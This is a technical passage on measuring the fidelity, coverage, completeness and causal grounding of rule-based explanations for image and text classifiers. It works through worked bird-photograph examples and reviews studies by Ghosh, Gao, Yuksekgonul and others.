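Another remedy is class-balanced fidelity, which averages the rule's agreement with the classifier on positive decisions and on negative ones. *J-Miner* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to rank candidate concepts for rules about text classifiers. The warbler rule gets (70% + 98.75%)/2 ≈ 84%, and the empty rule gets 50% however rare the class is.

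The problem grows with the number of classes. If a classifier divides 1,000 photographs evenly among 200 species, each species gets five. A rule for one species that never fires agrees with the classifier on the other 995 photographs, so its fidelity is 99.5%. Two hundred such rules also average 99.5%, even though they don't assign a species to any photograph. Their fidelity is 0% if it is instead measured as the share of photographs for which the rules give the same species as the classifier.

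Barbiero and colleagues reported 99.86% fidelity on CUB. If that figure is an average over yes-or-no decisions for each species, the rules could still miss 28% of the photographs that the network assigns to a typical species, because such a species accounts for only 0.5% of all photographs, and 0.14% is 28% of 0.5%.

Another number in the same table suggests that they averaged in some other way. The older ψ network has a fidelity of 77.3% on CUB. If that were the share of yes-or-no decisions on which formula and network agree, a typical ψ formula would disagree with the network on 23% of all photographs, about 45 times the number that show the species. Such formulas could hardly have reached the F1 score of 76% that Ciravegna and colleagues reported for them. A measure that gives positive and negative decisions equal weight would fit both numbers, and by that measure 99.86% would be an excellent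 result.

### Coverage

Coverage is the share of cases to which a set of rules is applied, and it depends on what happens when no rule fires. If the default answer is "other bird", the warbler rule covers all 1,000 photographs and accounts for 930 of the classifier's decisions. If photographs that match no rule instead go to another model or get no answer, the rule covers only 150 photographs (15%) and accounts for 140 decisions. Fidelity, measured on the covered photographs, is 93% in both cases.

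Ghosh and colleagues train a selector, a small network that gives each image a probability π of going to the rules. They define coverage as the average of these probabilities over the m training images:

coverage = (1/m) Σⱼ π(cⱼ)

where cⱼ stands for the concepts of image j. Once training is over, an image goes to the rules if its probability is at least 0.5. The average can then differ from the real share. If every image has a probability of 0.6, the formula gives 60%, but all the images go to the rules.

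### Length and stability

To measure length, Barbiero and colleagues convert each formula to an OR of ANDs and count its terms, which gives three for the warbler rule. Based on psychological research into short-term memory, they estimate that a layperson can handle at most about nine terms. This limit is only a rough guide, since a reader can look back at a printed rule. The conversion can also make a simple rule look very long, such as "at least 5 of these 10 concepts".

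A rule's length is informative only alongside its fidelity. Suppose dropping ¬red_crown makes the warbler rule fire on 30 more photographs, and the classifier labels only five of them "warbler". The rule is a third shorter, but its fidelity falls from 93% to 91%.

Barbiero and colleagues measure stability with their consistency score. As they describe it, the score ignores negation, so a rule that requires a yellow breast and a rule that forbids one would count as consistent.

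The wording of a rule can also change between training runs without changing many decisions. Suppose a second run replaces ¬red_crown with eye_ring, and the new rule fires on 145 photographs, 138 of them among the original 150. The two rules share only two of the four distinct literals they contain, but they both fire on 138 of the 157 photographs where at least one does. This is acceptable to someone using the rule to predict the classifier's decisions, but not to someone using it to learn which features the classifier depends on, because one rule uses the crown and the other uses the eye ring.

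### What the concepts could support

Low fidelity can mean that the rule is poor, or that no rule over the same concepts could do much better. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, introduced a score that helps to tell which. The concept completeness score is the share of a classifier's accuracy above chance that someone could recover from a given set of concepts:

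η = (sup_g P[y = argmax h(g(v(x)))] − a) / (P[y = argmax f(x)] − a)

Here f is the whole network, y is the true label and a is the accuracy of random guessing. The method cuts the network at some layer and computes the concept scores v(x) from the activations there. A function g turns these scores back into activations, and h, the rest of the network, turns the activations into a class. The symbol sup_g means that g is the best possible function. In practice, Yeh and colleagues train a small network with 500 hidden units as g, so a low score may also mean that g was trained badly.

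Their animal classifier distinguishes 50 classes with an accuracy of 90%, and guessing would give 2%. If the best g reached 75% using some set of concepts, the score would be

(0.75 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.83

For a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, also with 90% accuracy, they report a score of 0.97 with just four concepts. Guessing gives 50% accuracy on this task, so a score of 0.97 means the concepts alone supported an accuracy of about 89%.

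Adding a single concept can make the score jump. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a classifier that computes the XOR of several concepts, each present half the time and independent of the others. The score is 1 with all the concepts but 0 if any one is missing, because the missing concept reverses the answer half the time. They divide the credit using Shapley values, which average the gain from adding a concept over every order in which the concepts could be added. For the XOR of two concepts, the first one added contributes 0 and the second contributes 1, so each averages 0.5.

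No particular rule appears in the formula. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) has a simpler version that makes this visible. For a single yes-or-no concept c and a classifier h that outputs +1 or −1, the best achievable agreement with the classifier is

S = ½ + ½ Σ |E[h | c = ℓ]| · P(c = ℓ), summed over ℓ = present and ℓ = absent

Suppose the concept is "the warbler rule's condition holds". The classifier's average output is (140 − 10)/150 = 0.867 on the 150 photographs where the condition holds, and (60 − 790)/850 = −0.859 on the other 850. This gives S = ½ + ½ (0.867 × 0.15 + 0.859 × 0.85) = 0.93, the same as the rule's fidelity. If the rule is reversed, so that it predicts "warbler" whenever the condition fails, its fidelity falls to 7%, but S is still 0.93 because the best predictor would reverse the prediction again.

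The empty rule is a problem here too. A concept present in every photograph is useless, yet the formula gives it 0.8. If completeness is measured against the classifier's own outputs and random guessing has an accuracy of 0.5, the concept's completeness would be (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. Such a concept scores zero only if a is the accuracy of always giving the most common answer.

Even a completeness of 1 doesn't guarantee that a faithful rule exists. The original completeness score compares predictions with true labels, so g could match the network's accuracy while making different mistakes. Also, g receives an unrounded score for every concept in every part of the image, including any information that has leaked into those scores. A rule that uses only whether concepts are present or absent has less information.

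A complete set can also include concepts that aren't sensible. For example, one concept Yeh and colleagues found in the animal classifier was a grass texture, which helped it recognise squirrels, rabbits and bobcats. Ghosh and colleagues use the completeness score to check the combined concepts selected by several rule sets.

### Right answers from wrong concepts

Gao and colleagues trained language models to classify text, for example as spam or as toxic, and then extracted short rules from them. Their method translates a model's internal activations into words from its vocabulary. Each word is treated as a yes-or-no concept, which is present if the word ranks among the top three at any position in the text, at any of the layers they inspect. The word usually doesn't occur in the text itself. In "the 1st twilight is soooo bad", for instance, the concept "amazing" is present because of "soooo".

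For each task, the method keeps the 16 concepts whose frequency differs most between the classifier's two answers. It then fits a weighted sum, or a Boolean formula with at most five literals, to the classifier's predictions. Across six two-class tasks, the weighted sums reached an average fidelity of 88.8%, while always giving the more common answer would reach about 54%. The Boolean formulas averaged 86%, and a single concept reached 76.7%.

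When Gao and colleagues kept the 16 concepts but fitted the weights to the true labels instead of the classifiers' predictions, fidelity hardly changed, at 88.7%. The classifiers were right about most texts, so an accurate rule will usually agree with them. On the 281 texts that the classifiers got wrong, the rules fitted to their predictions repeated 66% of the mistakes, and the rules fitted to the true labels repeated 64%. The rules therefore repeat mistakes mostly because of the choice of concepts, or because some texts would mislead any such rule.

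Next, they ran the rules without the classifier. A separate, much smaller network, which they call a reader, had to predict the 16 concepts from the text, and the unchanged weighted sum then gave the answer. They trained one reader only to predict the concepts and another to match the classifier's verdict as well. In the table, fidelity is in per cent, and the concept score is an F1 score that would be 1 if the reader reproduced the classifier's concepts exactly:

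| Task | Fidelity, classifier's own concepts | Fidelity, concepts-only reader | Fidelity, reader also trained on verdicts | Concept score, concepts-only reader | Concept score, reader also trained on verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 98.3 | 97.3 | 98.7 | 0.919 | 0.914 |
| Sentiment | 84.3 | 90.2 | 92.0 | 0.571 | 0.564 |
| Formality | 95.3 | 92.3 | 95.5 | 0.738 | 0.696 |
| Film reviews | 89.5 | 92.7 | 94.2 | 0.738 | 0.721 |
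| Toxicity | 90.5 | 89.0 | 89.8 | 0.682 | 0.672 |
| Sarcasm | 75.0 | 84.8 | 89.3 | 0.466 | 0.363 |
| Average | 88.8 | 91.1 | 93.3 | 0.686 | 0.655 |

Concept agreement is perfect by definition when the rules use the classifier's own concepts. Replacing these with predicted concepts introduced many errors but raised average fidelity. Training the concept reader on verdicts raised fidelity further but made its concepts less accurate. This reader got all 16 concepts right on 17% of texts and was wrong about four concepts per text on average. Fidelity rose the most on sarcasm, where the reader's concepts were least reliable.

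This can happen because fidelity depends only on the final answer. Sixteen concepts have 65,536 possible combinations, and the rule maps each one to one of two answers. An error that moves the weighted total towards the classifier's answer may remove a disagreement but can't create one. When the reader was trained on verdicts, 91% of the changes in the total went in that direction. The new concepts turned disagreement into agreement on 8.3% of texts and did the opposite on 3.9%.

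The reader had probably learned to predict the verdict and output concepts that fit it. When Gao and colleagues trained the same small network to predict the verdict without any concepts, it reached 92.8% fidelity, and the difference from the 93.3% was not significant on any task. Even the reader trained only on concepts was not fully independent of the classifier, because Gao and colleagues used agreement with the classifier to choose which training checkpoint to keep.

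The same thing can happen with photographs. Suppose one shows a warbler from behind, and the classifier recognises the bird by its tail. A detector that reports only visible features finds no yellow breast, so the warbler rule doesn't fire and fidelity falls. Detectors trained on CUB's voted labels seem instead to recognise the species and output its typical features. Such a detector outputs "yellow breast", so the rule fires and agrees with the classifier, although no yellow breast is visible in the photograph.

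### Rules written on request

Models that accept both images and text can write rules themselves. Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, tested four of them on flowers, pets, textures and the small images of CIFAR-10. In each trial, a model saw one or five labelled examples of two to four classes and had to classify a new image. The five conditions were to give only the label, add a short explanation, list the decisive features, write IF-THEN rules for all the classes and name the one that applied, or write axioms in description logic, a restricted form of first-order logic for defining classes. Such an axiom could define a warbler as anything with a thin bill and a yellow breast.

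Each model did 104 trials per condition. The table shows accuracy in per cent:

| Condition | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemma 4 26B | Qwen3 VL 8B | Llama 4 Scout | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 96.9 | 94.4 | 95.1 | 88.5 | 93.8 |
| Free text | 97.2 | 94.1 | 92.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |
| Feature list | 96.9 | 93.1 | 93.8 | 88.5 | 93.1 |
| IF-THEN rules | 95.8 | 94.4 | 92.4 | 86.5 | 92.3 |
| Description logic | 96.2 | 92.4 | 83.0 | 88.9 | 90.1 |

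Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues conclude that explaining is harder than predicting alone, since the average falls with every step towards formality, but Qwen accounts for most of that decline. The other three models together lost less than one point between the label-only condition and description logic, and Llama gained slightly. Showing five examples per class instead of one made a larger difference of seven points.

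Another language model graded the explanations from 1 to 5 on nine qualities, such as whether the features were visible and separated the chosen class from the others. The IF-THEN rules got the highest grades for specific detail (4.14) and for separating the classes (3.91). The description-logic axioms did much worse, scoring 2.97 for logical coherence, compared with 4.72 for the IF-THEN rules. On six of the nine qualities, the model's grades correlated fairly well with those of three researchers who graded 192 trials.

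None of the nine grades measures fidelity. The grader assessed how well an explanation supported the chosen label, but didn't test whether the rule would give the model's answer on other images. A rule can name a visible, distinctive feature that played no part in the decision. The prompt puts the rule before the label, so the rule's text could influence the answer. But the models classified about as well without writing a rule, so they evidently don't need one to reach a decision.

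The IF-THEN rules can be tested, however, by applying them to new images of the same classes and comparing the results with the labels the model gives when not asked for an explanation. Preferably, a person or a separate detector would judge whether each feature is present, because the model might adjust its judgements of the features to fit its label, as Gao and colleagues' reader seems to have done.

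### What to report

Only an intervention can show whether a classifier depends on the concepts in its rules, and combinations of concepts that no test image contains remain untested. Within these limits, a report on a rule-based explanation should give the following figures, measured on images that played no part in training the classifier or choosing the rules:

- for each class, the number of images in each of the four groups of the warbler table, from which readers can calculate fidelity, precision, recall and the empty-rule baseline themselves
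- the accuracy of the rules and of the classifier on the true labels, and the share of the classifier's mistakes that the rules repeat
- coverage after any cut-off, with a statement of what happens when no rule fires or several do
- the number of conjunctions and literals per class, counted for the same complete rules that produced the fidelity figure
- the overlap in literals between training runs, and how often the rules from different runs fire on the same images
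- the accuracy of each concept that the rules use, against labels for what the individual image shows
- the completeness score of the concepts, with the accuracy of always choosing the most common class as its zero point

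## Dividing the cases between several rule sets and an unexplained remainder

A single set of rules that must cover every image usually becomes long or unfaithful to the network. NeSyFOLD's rules disagreed with the network on more than half of the photographs when there were ten kinds of room. In 2023, Ghosh and colleagues instead assumed that a trained classifier behaves like several simple models, each valid for some of the images, plus a part that no simple model describes. Their method, "route, interpret and repeat", extracts the simple models one at a time and leaves the images that none of them covers without a rule.

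### One round of the method

The original classifier f₀ has a large part Φ, which turns an image x into a vector, and a small last part, which turns the vector into a score for each class. Φ never changes. Detectors compute the concept degrees c from its output, and each round k then has three steps:

1. A selector πₖ, a small neural network, receives the concept degrees and outputs the probability that this round's expert should handle the image.
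2. The expert gₖ, a network with an entropy layer, learns to imitate the current classifier fₖ₋₁ on the images that the selector gives it.
3. The last layers of the classifier learn to handle what is left. The result is the residual fₖ, which the next expert will imitate.

The selector and the expert learn together by minimising the selective risk:

R = [(1/m) Σⱼ L(xⱼ)] / ζ, with ζ ≥ τ

Here m is the number of training images, ζ is the coverage (the average of the selector's probabilities), and τ is the minimum coverage, which the developer sets. Dividing by the coverage makes the risk an average over the selected photographs only. If the selector picks 400 of 1,000 photographs and the expert's total loss on them is 40, the risk is (40/1,000)/0.4 = 0.1 per selected photograph. Without the minimum, the selector could keep the risk low by picking only a few easy photographs.

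The loss for one image is

L(x) = ℓ(fₖ₋₁(x), gₖ(c)) · πₖ(c) · (1 − π₁(c)) · … · (1 − πₖ₋₁(c))

where ℓ measures how far the expert's output is from that of the classifier it imitates. The other factors make up the routing probability, which is the chance that every earlier selector passes the image on and the current one keeps it. Suppose three selectors give a photograph 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. Its routing probabilities are 0.2 for the first expert, 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 for the second and 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.504 for the third, which leaves 0.056 for the remainder. After training there is no chance involved: the first selector to reach 0.5 takes the photograph, here the third.

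In most experiments, imitation has a weight of 0.9 or 0.99 in ℓ, and the true labels have the rest. A second loss covers all images regardless of the selector, because otherwise the expert could settle on the wrong subset before it has learned anything useful.

The residual's target is a difference between class scores, fₖ₋₁(x) − gₖ(c), and images that no selector has taken get the most weight. Taken literally, this means the later experts imitate the original classifier rather indirectly. Suppose the original gives a photograph 3 for "reed piper" and 2 for "other bird", and the first expert gives 2.5 and 0.5. Both score "reed piper" higher, but the differences are 0.5 and 1.5, so the target scores "other bird" higher. If the first selector does not take this photograph, the second expert learns from a residual whose target favours the wrong class, with only the small weight on the true label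 to correct it.

### Three rounds on 1,000 photographs

Suppose three rounds cover 40%, 30% and 15% of the photographs:

| Round | Photographs arriving | Taken by the expert | Expert correct | Passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 400 | 392 | 600 |
| 2 | 600 | 300 | 285 | 300 |
| 3 | 300 | 150 | 132 | 150 |

The experts cover 850 of the 1,000 photographs (85%) and classify 809 of those correctly (95%). The last residual classifies the other 150. If it gets 100 of them right, the whole system is 90.9% accurate, and 50 of its 91 mistakes are on photographs that no expert covers.

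Ghosh and colleagues repeat the rounds until the experts cover at least 90% of the images, the residual's accuracy falls below 70%, or an expert would have too few images to learn from reliably. In this example, the experts still cover less than 90% of the images, but the process stops because the residual is only 67% accurate.

As printed, the coverage requirement can be met without explaining any new images. ζ averages over all training images, including those already assigned to earlier experts, where the loss is close to 0. The second selector could therefore pick the first expert's 400 photographs again and exceed its minimum of 30% at almost no risk. The high total coverage in the experiments suggests that this did not happen, perhaps because the software counts coverage differently. The minimums are hard to read as shares of all images, because the six experts on CUB have a minimum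 of 20% each, which adds up to 120%.

### The rule for one photograph

To explain a decision, the method looks up the expert's scores for how much each concept matters to the predicted class. It keeps the concepts in the top percentile, sets the others to 0 and runs the expert again. If the prediction changes, it lowers the threshold by one percentile and tries again. Once the prediction matches the original, the remaining concepts form the conjunction.

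This check supports the positive literals better than the negated ones. Suppose the rule for a photograph is "grey legs and no wing bars". Wing bars already have a degree near 0, so keeping them or setting them to 0 makes almost no difference, and the check can't show that their absence matters. Setting a streaked breast to 0 also treats it as absent, so a bird that satisfies both literals but has a streaked breast might get a different prediction.

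The rules vary widely in length, and conjunctions of about 80 literals are too long for anyone to use as explanations. With a vision transformer, one expert needed about six concepts to explain a photograph of a rhinoceros auklet. With a ResNet, it took about 80 of the 108 concepts that Ghosh and colleagues used for CUB. On AwA2, which has 85 concepts, the ResNet's first expert needed about 80 for a weasel, while the transformer's sixth expert needed three.

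Ghosh and colleagues see the variety of rules as an advantage. For the bay-breasted warbler, grey legs appear only in the fourth expert's rules, a solid belly pattern only in the first's and a multicoloured back only in the second's. A single network produces one generic rule for the species. But this version of CUB gives all birds of a species the same labels, so the rules can't reflect labelled differences in plumage within a species. The rules probably differ because the detectors' scores vary between photographs, or because the experts select arbitrarily among attributes that identify the species equally well.

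An expert's rule also holds only for the images that reach that expert. "Grey legs, therefore bay-breasted warbler" is absurd as a rule about birds, and it may be false even of the classifier unless the reader adds that the first three selectors passed the photograph on and the fourth kept it. The printed rules omit these conditions, and the selectors are neural networks, so nobody can directly read why they keep an image or pass it on.

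### What the 2023 accuracies show

Ghosh and colleagues tested seven pairs of dataset and classifier. The first four rows of the table show accuracy as a fraction of 1. The last three show AUROC for medical tasks, two on skin lesions and one on effusion (fluid around the lungs) in chest X-rays.

| Dataset and classifier | Original classifier | Experts, covered images | Coverage | Experts and residual, all images | Residual alone (estimate) |
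|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, ResNet | 0.88 | 0.86 | 90% | 0.84 | 0.66 (0.55 to 0.76) |
| CUB, vision transformer | 0.92 | 0.91 | 95% | 0.90 | 0.71 (0.47 to 0.91) |
| AwA2, ResNet | 0.89 | 0.87 | 91% | 0.86 | 0.76 (0.64 to 0.87) |
| AwA2, vision transformer | 0.99 | 0.97 | 94% | 0.94 | 0.47 (0.25 to 0.66) |
| HAM10000 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 90% | 0.92 | |
| SIIM-ISIC | 0.85 | 0.84 | 94% | 0.82 | |
| Effusion | 0.91 | 0.87 | 98% | 0.86 | |

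The last column is not in the paper, but it follows from the other figures:

residual accuracy = (overall accuracy − coverage × experts' accuracy) / (1 − coverage)

For the first row this gives (0.84 − 0.90 × 0.86)/0.10 = 0.66. The published figures are rounded to two decimals, and dividing by 0.10 magnifies the rounding error. The ranges in parentheses show by how much. The formula doesn't work for AUROC, which also depends on comparisons between covered and uncovered images.

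Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the experts do not compromise the original classifier's performance. The comparison makes the experts look better than they are, because their score comes only from the covered images, which are easier. If the original ResNet classifier is also 66% accurate on the CUB remainder, it must be about 90% accurate on the covered images to reach 88% overall, and the experts trail it on those images by four points instead of two.

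As with the ImageNet rules of Geng and colleagues, these accuracies don't determine fidelity. If the experts are right on 86% of the covered photographs and the original classifier on 90%, the two could agree on 76% to 96% of them. The experts are trained to imitate the classifier, so agreement is probably near the top of that range, but Ghosh and colleagues do not report it. They also do not report how accurate the extracted rules would be if they made the predictions instead of the expert networks.

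The remainder is supposed to contain the hardest images, and Ghosh and colleagues report that the original classifier also does badly on them. But this can't fully explain the residual's low accuracy on AwA2 with the vision transformer, where the original classifier is wrong on only about 1% of all images. Even if all those mistakes fell in the 6% that the experts leave out, the original classifier would get 83% of the remainder right, or at least 73% allowing for rounding. The residual gets at most 66% right. Some of these images must therefore have become hard during the repeated refitting.

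A user would most want an explanation for the images in the remainder. On the same task, roughly half of the combined system's mistakes are on the 6% of images that no rule covers.

### Completeness and zeroing

Two further experiments on CUB, with the vision transformer, tested the concepts that the experts rely on most. The ten most important concepts reached a completeness score of 0.9, compared with 0.75 for a single entropy-layer network on concepts taken from the same classifier. Since the classifier is 92% accurate and random guessing would be 0.5% accurate, these scores correspond to accuracies of about 83% and 69%.

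The single network has one ranking of concepts per class, while each of the six experts has its own. With the experts, a class can therefore have up to 60 important concepts, although the model uses only ten for each photograph. The method is designed to work this way, but its result doesn't show that ten concepts chosen once per species would be enough to reach 83%.

In the other experiment, Ghosh and colleagues set the ten most important concepts to zero. Accuracy fell by 53% for the experts, 42% for the single network on the classifier's concepts, and 28% for a concept bottleneck model with the same kind of network. The experts clearly depend on their highest-ranked concepts. But a model that spreads its evidence over many redundant attributes would lose less accuracy and be just as faithful to the original classifier. The experiment also changes only the experts' inputs, so it can't show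 whether the original classifier uses these concepts.

### Why accept a remainder?

Ghosh and colleagues argue that requiring one interpretable function for all the data lowers accuracy, because some images don't fit the function's form and the model has no other way to handle them. They prefer to allow a category of unexplainable images. They also find the order of the rounds useful because it shows which images only the last experts or the residual can handle. These images are candidates for closer inspection, and people who correct concepts by hand can start with them.

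These are good practical reasons, but they don't show that the remainder is uninterpretable. An image may end up there because a detector missed the wing bars, because the list lacks a concept the classifier uses, or because the species is rare. A better detector could fix the first problem, and a longer list could fix the second. The size of the remainder also depends partly on the developer's choice to stop at 90%.

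### A residual that corrects every prediction

The alternative is to let the residual contribute to every decision. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, convert a trained classifier into a concept model by computing concept degrees from its internal vector and fitting a sparse weighted sum g to them. In the hybrid version, they then fix g and add a second linear model r, which receives the whole vector:

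class scores = g(concepts) + r(vector)

Training r on all the images recovers most of the accuracy lost by using only the concepts. On CIFAR-100, where 170 concepts are too few to distinguish 100 classes, accuracy rises from 52.0% to 68.0%, close to the original classifier's 70.1%. On CUB, it rises from 58.8% to 61.0%, compared with 61.2% for the original.

A gain of 16 points means that the residual changed the answer on at least 16% of the CIFAR-100 images. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that it does so mainly where the concept model is unsure and probably wrong. This improves accuracy, but the explanation doesn't change with the answer, because the concept weights were already fixed. Suppose the concepts give a bird scores of 2.0 for "reed piper" and 1.4 for "other bird", and the residual adds −0.5 and +0.4. The answer becomes "other bird" by 1.8 to 1.5, while the list of weights still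 favours "reed piper". Yuksekgonul and colleagues acknowledge that the residual may dominate when the concepts are insufficient, and suggest limiting it explicitly in future work.

In the comparison by Ghosh and colleagues, the hybrid scored higher than the experts with their residual on six of the seven tasks. They attribute this to the hybrid's residual, which learns from all the data to correct the concept model's mistakes, while their own residual does not correct the experts' mistakes. However, their system uses only the concepts, through the selectors and one expert, to classify a covered image, whereas the hybrid's residual contributes to every prediction.

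The difference matters when someone edits the model. Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained classifiers on pictures in which, for example, every table appeared with a dog, then tested them on tables without dogs. Removing the misleading concept and rescaling the other weights raised accuracy by 9.3 points without the residual and by 5.8 with it, presumably because the residual still contained information about the dog. When 30 volunteers chose which concepts to remove in a similar test, the gains were almost equal (9.9 and 9.4 points). *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) reports that adding the residual improved predictions slightly but did not significantly change how quickly they improved when users corrected concepts.

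More recent work still adds residuals to every prediction. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* finds that residuals raise accuracy when the list of concepts is incomplete, without much effect on concept detection. It also models how the residual varies with the concepts, and developers can inspect this relationship.

### Moving the experts to another hospital

In a follow-up on chest X-rays, *Distilling BlackBox to Interpretable models for Efficient Transfer Learning*, Ghosh, Yu and Batmanghelich (2023) found that the early experts tended to cover all the patients who had a rare disease, which left no room for different rules for different subgroups. They therefore set a minimum coverage for each class, equal to the total minimum multiplied by the class's share of the images. If the printed formula is right, this minimum barely constrains coverage of the rare class. About 3% of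 the test images show pneumonia, so a total minimum of 60% would require an expert to cover only 2% of the pneumonia images.

With four or five experts per disease, coverage was between 90% and 97%. The experts' AUROC equalled or slightly exceeded the original classifier's for all five diseases, again with the hardest images left out. With the residual added, the system's AUROC was 0.01 lower than the original's for effusion (0.91 against 0.92), pneumonia (0.78 against 0.79) and pneumothorax, a collapsed lung (0.90 against 0.91).

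They then moved the first three experts for three of the diseases to X-rays from a different hospital, using between 2.5% and 15% of its training images. Those images have no concept labels, so the old detectors supplied the labels, but only for images that the old classifier got right. The selectors always needed retraining to route the new images to suitable experts. When the experts were retrained too, they beat a retrained copy of the original classifier by about 5% on effusion and on cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart). With 2.5% of the data, this took about 120,000 times less computation. The result is good evidence that small experts can adapt a classifier with little computation. It is weaker evidence for the rules, because nobody checked the concepts against the new hospital's images.

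In *Tackling Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2023) used the method on the water birds and land birds, after retraining the classifier to ignore the background. The experts covered 91% of the photographs and got 91.0% of them right. With the residual included, accuracy was 90.2%, compared with 95.0% for the retrained classifier. By the same calculation as before, the residual was right on about 82% of the remaining photographs, so these were not much harder than the rest.

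### Making the routing readable

The simplest readable selector is the rules themselves. *Hybrid Predictive Model* (2019) describes a system with a list of rules for "yes" and a list for "no". A case that satisfies a "yes" rule gets that answer, a case that satisfies only a "no" rule gets the other, and a case that satisfies neither goes to a black-box model. For the reed piper, the lists could be:

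grey_legs ∧ ¬wing_bars → reed_piper

¬grey_legs ∧ ¬wing_bars → other_bird

Every bird with wing bars then goes to the black box, and anyone can see why. This approach needs no separate selector, but the rules must be reliable wherever they apply. A trained selector, by contrast, can avoid sending an image to an expert that would misclassify it. *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* (2023) defines a system's transparency as the share of cases handled by the interpretable part, and measures and optimises the trade-off between transparency and accuracy.

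Most recent mixtures of image models, including that of De Santis and colleagues, still use neural selectors. *A Heterogeneous Mixture of Experts Framework for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2026), which is not specific to images, combines small decision trees with other simple models, and discusses an earlier design that routes inputs with a linear function. If the inputs were concepts, this function would have one weight for each pair of concept and expert. The weights would be easy to print, but the function couldn't express a routing condition such as "exactly one of grey legs and wing bars".

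Other researchers describe the routing after training. *Beyond Routing* (2026) predicts how strongly an image activates each expert's gate in a vision network, using 66 interpretable properties and 1,854 images. *RouterInterp* (2026) looks for the internal features that most affect whether an expert is chosen, and has a language model summarise them in words. No single concept captured an expert's behaviour, but several together made it understandable. Such descriptions need their own fidelity score, since the network doesn't use them for routing.

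How often a selector uses an expert is a poor guide to how well that expert has learned its concepts. In *ConceptM³oE* (2026), a system for diagnosing tumours, the expert with the largest total weight learned relatively few concepts well, because diagnosis and concept prediction were separate training objectives.

The selectors of Ghosh and colleagues should be easier to explain than most, because they receive concept degrees instead of the image. As with the experts, one could tabulate their rounded inputs and outputs and extract a rule such as "no wing bars, therefore first expert". The full explanation of a decision would then join the routing rule to the expert's rule, which would make the conjunction longer and add a second source of disagreement with the network.

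## Testing whether the classifier depends on the concepts in its rules

A rule can match every decision of a classifier and still name a concept that the classifier ignores. This happens when the named concept always occurs together with the one the classifier uses. Suppose a classifier separates ducks from finches only by whether there is water in the background, and suppose every duck in the test photographs is swimming:

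| Flat beak | Water | Photographs | Classifier | Rule "flat beak, therefore duck" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 500 | duck | duck |
| yes | no | 0 | finch | duck |
| no | yes | 0 | duck | finch |
| no | no | 500 | finch | finch |

The beak rule and the rule "water, therefore duck" both have a fidelity of 100%. Only the two rows without photographs could distinguish them. One can fill those rows by photographing ducks on land, or by changing the concepts inside the network and checking whether the prediction changes.

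### Why finding a concept in the activations is not enough

A probe may well find "flat beak" in this classifier's activations, but that would not show that the classifier uses it. According to *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022), even scores along a random direction in the activations carry some information about the class. *Explaining Language Models' Predictions with High-Impact Concepts* (2023) compares the problem to ice cream and sunburn, which are both more common in hot weather although neither causes the other. In its experiments on language models, switching off the concepts found by earlier methods often barely changed the predictions.

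Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, trained a skin-cancer classifier on photographs with no microscope lens in view. They then inserted a lens into test photographs, mostly ones of melanoma, and used these to examine the classifier. The classifier can't have learned to rely on the lens, but a linear probe assigned the lens up to 12% of the total importance of 18 concepts and classes, about twice what an equal split would give. The lens's score rose with the correlation between lens and melanoma in the test photographs, so it measured a property of those photographs more than of the classifier.

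Their own method, ICON, splits the variation in a layer's activations among all the concepts and the class at once. Where two concepts could explain the same variation, ICON attributes it to the stronger one. For the classifier trained on images without the lens, ICON attributed less than 1% of the variation in the last two layers to the lens. For classifiers trained with the lens as a shortcut, the figure in the output layer rose to 43% as the shortcut grew stronger. ICON also reports how much variation none of the listed concepts explains, which can reveal that a concept such as "water" is missing from the list.

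Rane and colleagues found that the early layers of both kinds of classifier detected the lens, but the clean one filtered it out before the output. This is good evidence that a network can detect a concept without using it. But ICON analyses activations without changing them, so it could not separate flat beaks from water either if the two always occurred together in the test photographs.

### Sets of concepts that keep or overturn a decision

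Canizales and colleagues do change the activations. They cut the classifier in two: an encoder, which turns the image into a vector, and a head, which turns the vector into a class. They erase concepts from the vector, run the head again and look for two kinds of set:

- An abductive explanation is a minimal set of concepts that keeps the decision when all the others are erased.
- A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of concepts whose erasure changes the decision when all the others stay.

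"Minimal" means that no smaller part of the set would work. A set of five concepts can be minimal even if a different set of two also works.

Suppose that for one photograph of a duck, the concepts are water, a flat beak and reeds, and erasing them gives these results:

| Concepts kept | Decision |
|---|---|
| all three | duck |
| water, beak | duck |
| water, reeds | duck |
| beak, reeds | duck |
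| water | duck |
| beak | finch |
| reeds | finch |
| none | finch |

The abductive explanations are {water} and {beak, reeds}. The contrastive explanations are {water, beak} and {water, reeds}, because erasing either pair leaves one concept that isn't enough on its own. Erasing any single concept doesn't change the decision, so a test that erases one concept at a time would wrongly suggest that it depends on none of them.

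Joining the abductive explanations with OR gives water ∨ (beak ∧ reeds), which describes the whole table. The contrastive explanations give the same function as an AND of ORs, (water ∨ beak) ∧ (water ∨ reeds). Both formulas describe how the decision on one photograph changes when concepts are erased, but a class-level rule would also have to hold for other photographs.

Some explanations include concepts that the image lacks. These are marked with a minus because their strength in the image (the centred cosine) is negative. For example, the explanation {rack(+), industrial(−)} for a deer corresponds to the conjunction rack ∧ ¬industrial, where "rack" probably means antlers. Erasing a concept sets its strength to zero, so erasing "industrial" here raises its strength from a negative value and makes the image more industrial.

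### Erasure as a projection

The erasure takes place in CLIP's space, where each concept has its text-derived direction, and linear maps connect that space with the classifier's. If all concept directions were at right angles, one could erase a concept by subtracting the part of the image vector z that lies along the concept's direction c, a vector of length 1:

r = z − (c·z)c

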